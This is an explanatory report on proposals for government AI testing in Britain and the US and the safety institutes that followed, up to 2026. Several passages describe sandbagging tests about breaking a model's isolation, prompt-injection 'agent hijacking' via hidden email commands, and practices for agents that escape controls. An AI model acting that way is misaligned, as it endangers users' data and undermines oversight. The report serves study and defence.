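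The promise of access did not specify which models the companies would share, how long before release they would share them, or whether testers would get the weights or only an API. It also did not commit the companies to do anything if the taskforce found a dangerous ability.

### Four plans for finding out more

Former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national laboratory for AI safety, with the working name Sentinel, in *A New National Purpose*, which Blair's policy institute published on 13 June 2023. Three days later, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that developers report to officials before, during and after training. GovAI published their plan as the authors' own view.

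In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for monitoring of AI across the economy. The same month, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, listed priorities for the taskforce in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* He wrote it while on paternity leave and warned that Anthropic might not share his views.

| Plan | Task | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Study developers' reports and advise the rest of government | Reports from before training until after release, plus use of the model shortly before release | None, because companies would take part voluntarily |
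| Blair and Hague | Test, understand and control advanced AI, and support a regulator | Code and other details of models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Track the inputs, uses and harms of AI | Companies' disclosures, regulators' inspections and incident reports | Regulators' existing powers, with new duties to disclose if companies refuse |
| Clark | Test frontier models for misuse and misalignment | Mostly APIs, with weights for some models | None of its own, though the government might make release depend on a test |

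### Reports before training

Early access to a finished model gives officials little time to prepare. Suppose a company starts training a model on 1 March, finishes in June and releases it on 1 October. If the company gives the government access a month before release, officials first see the model on 1 September. Under Mulani and Whittlestone's plan, the company would ideally have sent its first report by 1 February, seven months earlier.

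The report would give the planned compute and training time, the number and type of chips, and their location and owner. It would also describe the model's intended uses and the scores the company expected. Later versions would add the results of every test the company had run, including tests for bias, deception and help with cyberattacks. Only models above some level of compute or general ability would need a report.

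Mulani and Whittlestone saw these reports as a complement to direct access, because companies could run some tests that the government did not yet have the skills for, and because testers cannot discover facts such as the number of chips by asking a model questions. The staff would be a policy manager and two experts, perhaps on loan from research groups. They would advise regulators, standards bodies and the government's security advisers.

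The plan was based on interviews with researchers, civil servants and staff at AI companies, which may explain why it took care to address the companies' worries. Only a few trusted officials would see the full reports, and rules agreed with the companies would determine who else could receive the information. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where Whittlestone worked, recommended the same pilot to the government.

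Three people could not have checked much of what they read. A company could also avoid reporting dangerous capabilities by not testing for them, such as by never checking whether its model could help with weapons. Mulani and Whittlestone recognised that their plan might discourage testing, and suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, possibly including some protection from liability. These assurances would make companies more willing to report, but the government might then learn of a serious danger after promising not to act on the report.

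### Monitoring AI in use

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to collect information on how hospitals and employers use AI models after training, which reports on training runs don't cover. It also wanted information on the data and compute that go into AI, how developers test it, and side effects such as pollution and loss of privacy. Government research funding supported the work, but the conclusions were the institute's own.

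The institute reviewed what private organisations already tracked. The AI Incident Database depends on news stories and volunteers' reports, so it probably misses small faults that affect many people. The research group Epoch keeps a database of large models, but it can only use what developers publish, so it misses secret ones. A government can fill these gaps because it can promise confidentiality and, if necessary, require disclosure by law.

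Regulators would supply much of the detail. The medicines regulator already deals with the makers of diagnostic devices, for example, so it can judge what a faulty AI diagnosis means for patients better than a central office can. The institute compared several ways for regulators to learn more, each with a drawback:

- In a *regulatory sandbox*, companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Regulators see products before they go on sale, but in one survey almost two-thirds said that they had badly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs.
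- Compulsory incident reports can reveal patterns across companies, but a company that fears a penalty may keep quiet.
- Rewards can encourage employees to report wrongdoing. If the reward is a share of the fine, however, an employee may wait for the offence to get worse.

The institute suggested a central body to deal directly with developers of foundation models. It could notice when faults found by regulators in different fields had the same cause, and send the developer one request instead of several.

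The institute wanted to start with three pilots, in which officials would keep a public record of harms caused by AI, collect figures on compute from sources such as company accounts and import duties, and ask developers to report large training runs. The first had strong expert support. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96 percent agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

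This plan would have covered far more of the harm AI was already doing than the other three plans. It would have been less useful for finding out what a new model could do, because officials would mostly have collected other people's test results.

### A laboratory on the scale of DeepMind

Sentinel's scientists would have done such tests themselves. Blair and Hague wanted them to develop ways to examine and contain advanced AI, and to decide which tests to publish and which to keep secret so that developers could not train models on them. The scientists would also look for new kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily. The laboratory would study the most capable models without trying to build more capable ones. If it concluded that superintelligent AI was likely within two years, it could help countries coordinate a slowdown.

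Blair and Hague gave Sentinel this mix of jobs because researchers kept discovering new abilities in existing models, so officials could not write sensible rules without doing research. They hoped that within five years it would become the technical centre of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

Companies could begin by pledging to share their code. Later, countries could make membership compulsory for large developers, or bar their governments from buying powerful models that Sentinel had not tested. This ban would give Sentinel some leverage without a licensing law, but a developer that earned most of its money from private customers could ignore it.

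The main obstacle was cost. Blair and Hague used DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide, and thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter globally. At DeepMind's rate of spending, the taskforce's £100 million would have lasted about five weeks. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory* reported that they also wanted to wind down the functions of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which they blamed for failing to keep the country at the forefront.

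Sentinel's independence was also uncertain. Blair and Hague suggested that someone like the head of a leading AI company could run it, and that the government could offer developers public data for training their models in return for cooperation. Both ideas would have helped Sentinel get expertise and access, but they would also have tied it more closely to the companies it was meant to test.

### Clark's priorities and his staffing list

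Clark thought a much smaller team could do useful work if it focused on frontier models. He ranked its possible tasks from P0, without which nothing else would be useful, to P3, which would be nice to have.

- **P0:** be able to put any question to any frontier model.
- **P1:** develop tests for misuse and for *misalignment*, meaning a tendency to pursue aims that the developer did not intend.
- **P2:** test for effects on society, improve the science of evaluation, publish a review of the field every six months, and suggest regulations.
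- **P3:** give grants to other researchers.

The team would use P0 to check companies' claims, to find out whether criminals could misuse widely available models, and to examine new models before release. Clark expected an API to be enough for about 90 percent of this work. The team would need to run models itself mainly when no API existed, as with Meta's LLaMA, whose weights had leaked.

For P1, Clark wanted the team to choose dangers that a government could judge better than a company, for example by comparing a model's answers with classified information. He also gave an example of a misalignment test, though he admitted it might turn out to be a bad one. Testers would ask a model how its developers had isolated it from other computers and how someone could break that isolation, then look for signs that it was deliberately giving worse answers than it could. Such a test is hard to interpret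 because a wrong answer may show only that the model does not know.

His staffing list adds up to between 15 and 20 people.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Engineers to build software for running and questioning models | 3 |
| Engineers to maintain the computers | 2 |
| Engineer in charge of the collection of tests | 1 |
| Researchers, engineers and subject experts to develop tests | 5–10 |
| Communications specialist | 1 |
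| Technical project managers | 2 |
| Full-time leader | 1 |
| **Total** | **15–20** |

By a rough calculation with invented prices, this would need only a small part of the £100 million. A team of 20 people at £150,000 each would cost £3 million a year. Renting 80 accelerators all year at £2 an hour each, enough to run ten copies of a model the size of GPT-3, would add £1.4 million. At £4.4 million a year in total, the taskforce could have paid for such a team for more than 20 years.

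Hiring the team would have been harder than funding it. Clark warned that government taskforces usually have far fewer technical staff than this, and that officials who cannot test a model themselves end up believing what companies tell them. He expected government machines to be slow and outdated, so he wanted the team to rent computers from commercial cloud providers. The team would therefore not have had to wait for the supercomputers that the compute review had recommended. His list probably should have included someone responsible for security, since the team would handle unreleased models and perhaps classified information.

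Clark warned most strongly about the tests themselves. He compared evaluating AI to a scene in *The Simpsons* in which a man keeps stepping on rakes that hit him in the face. He said the software is poor or undocumented, tests are easy to use incorrectly, and new ones are expensive to develop. In hundreds of conversations, he had met policymakers who assumed that reliable tests already existed for fairness or for whether AI could help with biological weapons.

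Stanford's HELM paper had already reported a case in which presenting the same multiple-choice questions differently changed which of two models scored higher. A minister who blocked a release because of one such score would have struggled to defend the decision. Clark thought the taskforce would help policymakers even if it only tried hard to evaluate models and showed where it had failed.

### What had changed since 2021

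In their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI broadly, using only the access a customer would have. In 2023, Clark wanted government experts to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before customers could use them, and Whittlestone wanted reports before training began.

Several events in between could explain the change. ARC had tested GPT-4 before its release, OpenAI had stopped publishing the figures that outsiders used to estimate compute, and Whittlestone and Clark had joined the researchers who proposed routine tests for extreme risks. Whittlestone also commented on Clark's essay, so their new plans were not entirely independent.

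Clark gave broad monitoring a lower priority partly because others were already doing it. He co-chaired Stanford's AI Index, and Hogarth had helped write another annual review, the *State of AI Report*. He also thought policy organisations spent too much time "producing paper" with little effect. Universities and companies were already working on tests for bias and other social effects, so he ranked these below tests for misuse.

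This ranking was advice to one small team, so he may still have wanted the rest of government to monitor AI. The review he ranked P2 was also a summary by experts, not the regular measurements he and Whittlestone had proposed. But under his ranking, someone else would have had to make those measurements, and the white paper's central functions were still many months away.

Clark kept the earlier paper's argument that governments need their own technical staff. He now feared that without them, companies would gain control of their own regulation while building ever more capable systems. He imagined the government telling a company that it could release a new model only if British experts tested it first. In July 2023 the taskforce had a promise of access, but no law let the government impose that condition.

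## Which ideas the 2023 institutes adopted

On 2 November 2023, the British government turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The United States announced a similar institute the same week, and President Joe Biden signed an order requiring developers of very large models to report to the government. Both countries planned to test advanced models themselves, but neither gave its institute the power to make companies cooperate.

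### The British institute's mandate

The government's plan appears in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would test advanced AI systems, do its own safety research, and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. Its first tests would look for:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as committing cybercrime or getting hold of weapons
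- effects on society, such as biased answers, manipulation and loss of privacy
- weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, including poor protection of the model's weights
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or replicating without help

The institute could examine open models, and narrow systems if the possible harm was serious enough. A small model trained on biological data could therefore fall within its remit, even if it was far from the frontier in other ways.

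The department said that the institute was not a regulator, did not aim to declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. This made it harder for a company to present a test as a government certificate. However, if the testers found that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, they could warn the company and ministers, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

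The taskforce had £100 million for two financial years. The government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute would also get priority access to the new public supercomputers. The taskforce's original aims, using AI in public services and building British capability, stayed with the department.

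On 8 November, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the AI safety summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee why the government wanted its own testers (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford said companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also expected competition to shorten companies' tests. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival with a similar chatbot, but would be under great pressure to release its next model early. Mian added that the science of evaluation was still new, which strengthened the case for public funding.

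### The American institute and the executive order

The US Commerce Department put its institute inside NIST. In the UK government's press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the American and British institutes would help develop safety standards, build testing capabilities and share information. Vice President Kamala Harris also expected the American institute to give regulators technical guidance on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination. Like its British and Japanese counterparts, the American institute had no regulatory powers, according to IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*.

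Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and help provide testbeds. It also directed the Energy Department to develop tests for threats including nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

The order also made some reporting compulsory, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own limits, these thresholds applied:

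| What the company had | Threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training | About 320 times GPT-3's training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | About a third of GPT-3's training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | 10^20 operations a second at top speed | About 330,000 A100 accelerators |

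The lower threshold for biology partly addressed the objection that a small specialised model can be more dangerous than a large chatbot. The general threshold was high for 2023, so the order mainly covered models that companies had not yet trained. Meta's 21,400 accelerators would have needed about 15 months to reach 10^26 operations if they averaged 40 percent of an A100's top speed.

A company with a model above a threshold had to describe its current and planned training, its security, who held the weights, and the results of its red-teaming. Until NIST finished its guidelines, the company also had to include any tests it had run for biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Adding safeguards to a model with dangerous underlying abilities did not exempt a company from the rules.

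A company that had not run such tests had no results to report. Mulani and Whittlestone had expected this problem with their own reporting plan. The reporting rules also gave officials no right to test the model.

Biden told the Commerce Department to propose further rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In March, Whittlestone and colleagues had suggested identity checks for every customer, foreign or domestic, who wanted very large amounts of computing power.

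### Ten ideas compared

The table shows which of ten ideas from earlier proposals the institutes adopted in their first year or so. "Adopted" means an institute took on the work, whether or not its founders got the idea from the source in the second column.

| Idea | Main earlier source | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house technical staff | Whittlestone and Clark | Adopted: the taskforce's researchers became the core team | Adopted, within NIST |
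| Testing before release | ARC's tests of GPT-4; Shevlane and colleagues | Adopted, with companies' consent | Adopted, with companies' consent |
| Privileged model access | Brundage and colleagues | Altered: early access, mostly without weights | Altered: agreements with individual developers |
| Monitoring of research and deployment | Whittlestone and Clark | Altered: regular tests of public models, with usage data only a possibility | Mostly omitted |
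| Compute reporting | Whittlestone and colleagues' reply to the compute review | Omitted | Adopted by presidential order, outside the institute |
| Public compute | Future of Compute review; NAIRR Task Force | Adopted: priority on public supercomputers | Altered: a separate pilot for researchers |
| Measurement standards | NIST; the National Security Commission on AI | Altered: research and shared software instead of formal standards | Adopted |
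| Inspection powers | Ada Lovelace Institute | Omitted | Omitted |
| Study of societal harms | Buolamwini and Gebru; Ada Lovelace Institute | Adopted as one of four test areas | Adopted in planned guidance |
| International reporting | The Canadian and French plan for an AI panel | Adopted: the institute ran the secretariat | Altered: the government backed a report that Britain organised |

### Early access without the weights

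Brundage and colleagues had wanted auditors to receive private information. The British institute got access to models before customers did, but its access was often no deeper than theirs. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government was not asking for weights at that stage, because testers needed the same kind of access as the public would have. They would test a chatbot if the company planned to offer one, fine-tune the model if customers would be able to, and test the full model if the company planned to publish the weights.

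This rule covers the ways ordinary users could misuse a model. It works less well if someone steals the weights, or if the company later lets customers do more with the model. In the earlier Heron example, testers with only chatbot access might have missed the extra hacking ability that fine-tuning revealed.

The British testers got one valuable privilege, which Clifford called "logging-free access". This meant that companies would not use the testers' questions in any future version of a model.

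At the summit, nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's X. Clifford acknowledged that the agreement was not binding and that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

The American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

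### Monitoring and compute reporting

Of the ideas that reached the institutes, Whittlestone and Clark's proposal for broad monitoring was scaled back the most. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the British institute could collect data on how people use AI and help set up a way for the public to report harm, but it did not promise either.

The institute adopted the idea of repeating measurements. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that it regularly tests publicly available models to follow progress at the frontier. This is monitoring in Whittlestone and Clark's sense, though it follows what AI can do and not where people use it.

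The two governments differed most on compute. Biden's executive order required companies to report large training runs, while Britain relied on voluntary contact with them. British officials could learn about an American company's training run only if the company or the US government told them. The US approach was broader but less secure, because a later president could revoke the order without a vote in Congress.

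### Bias in the model and in its use

The British institute also considered societal harms. Clifford described a demonstration at the summit in which testers found that a model gave less ambitious advice when clues suggested that the person was working class. Testers could run such a test by asking for career advice twice and changing only the parents' jobs.

This kind of test does not help someone a particular employer has treated unfairly, and committee members doubted that the government was doing enough about such cases. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that the American institute would advise regulators on discrimination. Britain had only a voluntary standard for reporting the public sector's algorithms, and that standard had produced six reports in more than a year.

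Mian replied that existing regulators were already acting, and cited the data protection regulator's enforcement work. Clark thought it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if none of the regulators' legal powers needed updating for AI. Clifford answered that most AI makes familiar problems larger instead of creating new kinds, so regulators may need more staff and skills but not more powers. For example, medicines must be safe whether a person or a machine designs them.

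Clifford's argument is strong for medicines, because companies already need approval to sell them. It is weaker for hiring, because a regulator may never find out that an employer used AI to reject someone. According to IAPS, some analysts criticised the first institutes for specialising so much that they might neglect fairness and bias.

### Evidence that the proposals influenced the institutes

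Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper is connected to the British institute through several people. The paper thanks Clifford, who later helped design the taskforce, and Dario Amodei, who welcomed the institute by calling for "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models. Whittlestone commented on Clark's 2023 essay about the taskforce.

These links make it likely that Clifford knew the argument for government expertise, but they don't show that he relied on it. In his evidence he gave other reasons for the government's interest. Investment in AI had soared, and the public was already using ChatGPT. He repeated a rumour that training GPT-4 had cost 60 million dollars, and expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models of 2024, whose abilities nobody could predict.

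Clifford did not mention the 2021 paper, but that is weak evidence against its influence, because the MPs mostly asked him about the summit and the government's plans, not about who had first suggested a testing body.

The timing supports his explanation. The government announced a taskforce more than a year and a half after the 2021 proposal was published, but about five months after ChatGPT's release and the month after GPT-4's. Earlier proposals probably could not have produced the institute without the shock of those releases.

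But the shock does not explain why Britain chose to hire testers, since the EU saw the same products and wrote duties for developers into law. By 2023, British ministers could draw on several arguments for public expertise, and ARC's work on GPT-4 gave them an example of an outside test. Warnings from the heads of AI companies may also have mattered. The 2021 paper may have helped make the case for technical staff in government, but it is a less likely source for what those staff tested, because its pilot projects did not include tests for dangerous abilities.

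Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a 2021 paper that companies should not "mark their own work", and Mian later told MPs that the prime minister did not want companies "marking their own homework". The expression is common in Britain, so the prime minister could easily have used it without reading the paper.

The evidence that early proposals influenced American policy is weaker. Anthropic asked Congress in April 2023 to fund a NIST testbed for language models, and in October Biden told NIST to help provide testbeds. But Congress had already allowed NIST to build testbeds in 2022, and the National Security Commission on AI had proposed money for them in 2021. Biden's staff could have taken the idea from any of these sources.

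### The International AI Safety Report

The 28 countries at the summit agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Clifford told MPs that the UN's climate panel had inspired it. Canada and France had used the same model for their AI panel in 2018, so the plans for the report and the AI panel may be similar because both drew on the climate panel.

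Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair the report, and the British institute provided his secretariat. The countries would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests. The experts would summarise existing research and suggest priorities for further work, but would not recommend policies. Settling the report's purpose at the start avoided the kind of argument that had held back the Global Partnership on AI.

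One MP, Aaron Bell, worried that the report would be out of date by the time so many countries had agreed on it. Clifford answered that, partly for that reason, the next summit would be in about six months instead of a year. An interim report came out in time, in May 2024, and drew on expertise from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. The writers planned to finish the full version before a summit in Paris the next year.

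The report gives countries without a testing institute a shared account of the science. But it summarises existing research, so it can cover a company's unpublished work only if the company or a government tester shares it.

### The British institute after its first year

Ilott and Leung, who led the institute, wrote that it evaluated 16 models in its first year and that this included work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its three main methods included automated tests, which used hundreds of questions to estimate a model's abilities quickly, and red-teaming, in which experts on a threat worked through detailed scenarios with the model.

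The third method, a *human uplift study*, measures whether a model helps people do something harmful. For example, testers might give 200 beginners a harmless task that needs the same skills as making a weapon. All of them can use search engines, and half can also use the model. If 12 people succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. A question-and-answer test would not show whether beginners could understand and follow the model's advice. But uplift studies need many volunteers, so testers cannot easily repeat one for every new model.

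Other governments and some leading developers adopted Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. In April 2024 the British institute agreed to work with the American one, and the two later tested models together. The British institute did not publish all its results, because some contained sensitive material.

By the institute's first anniversary, the government planned to give it a legal basis. Ilott and Leung expected this to provide "power and independence", but did not say whether it would include a right to demand models. On 14 February 2025, the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute.

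### The American institute's replacement

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending compulsory reporting for large training runs after less than 15 months. His administration later replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of NIST.

The centre's priorities in a March presentation (NIST, 2026) include spreading AI through the American economy, competing with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The administration had also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Societal harms therefore had a much smaller place than the one Harris had described in 2023.

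CAISI continued the testing for dangerous abilities, checking models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. It also led a group of agencies that included the National Security Agency and the Energy Department. Some developers gave CAISI access to models before release and waived their terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards.

CAISI also studied *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as an email with a hidden command to forward the user's private files. The staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. An automated system then searched for attacks that worked and kept improving them. The staff could compare how hard models were to hijack by measuring how much searching an attack required.

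The system found strong attacks on leading models, and Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones. CAISI also found that fixed security benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt, as Anthropic had found with its crowdworkers in 2022. The comparison between Chinese and American models needs independent checking, because CAISI was also tasked with helping American AI succeed abroad.

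In June 2026, Trump partly returned to testing before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by limiting access to its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software flaws. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before other trusted partners received it. The order ruled out using this scheme to create compulsory licences.

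According to the Congressional Research Service, the new order focused on cybersecurity and gave much of the work to the NSA and other security agencies. A secret set of benchmarks would determine which models it covered. Large developers could still refuse to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find some risks. However, the government was still willing to use stronger measures, and had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

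By November 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that politics could affect the centre's findings, while others thought that reporting to the White House might bring it more influence and money. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right if the centre does not publish its findings.

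### NIST's newer tests and standards

Other parts of NIST have returned to its older methods. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a NIST testbed launched that month as using "sequestered" data, which NIST keeps from developers. Keeping test data from developers resembles Anthropic's 2023 proposal, but NIST already hid the photographs in its face recognition test, so it did not need a company to suggest the method.

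NIST has moved more slowly on a general standard for TEVV. In its *Outline* (2025), *evaluation* is the broadest term, and testing is one of several ways to do it. This could help people from different schools of testing understand each other. NIST did not plan to prescribe particular methods, because they were changing too quickly. It warned that many results would give only probabilities, and that knowledge is often split between the developer, who knows the model, and the customer, who knows how it will be used.

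NIST planned to give its draft to a private-sector committee, which could propose it as an international standard. By March 2026, five years after the defence commission had asked for regularly updated standards and tools, NIST had published only the draft's outline. It had also drafted more practical guidelines for automated tests.

NIST lists agreements with METR, the research organisation RAND and others that give CAISI access to private benchmarks. These agreements let government testers use outside expertise, but they don't give outside evaluators a right to examine a company's models. Some members of Congress wanted to go further with the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

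In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. They include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before resuming work, and telling the government.
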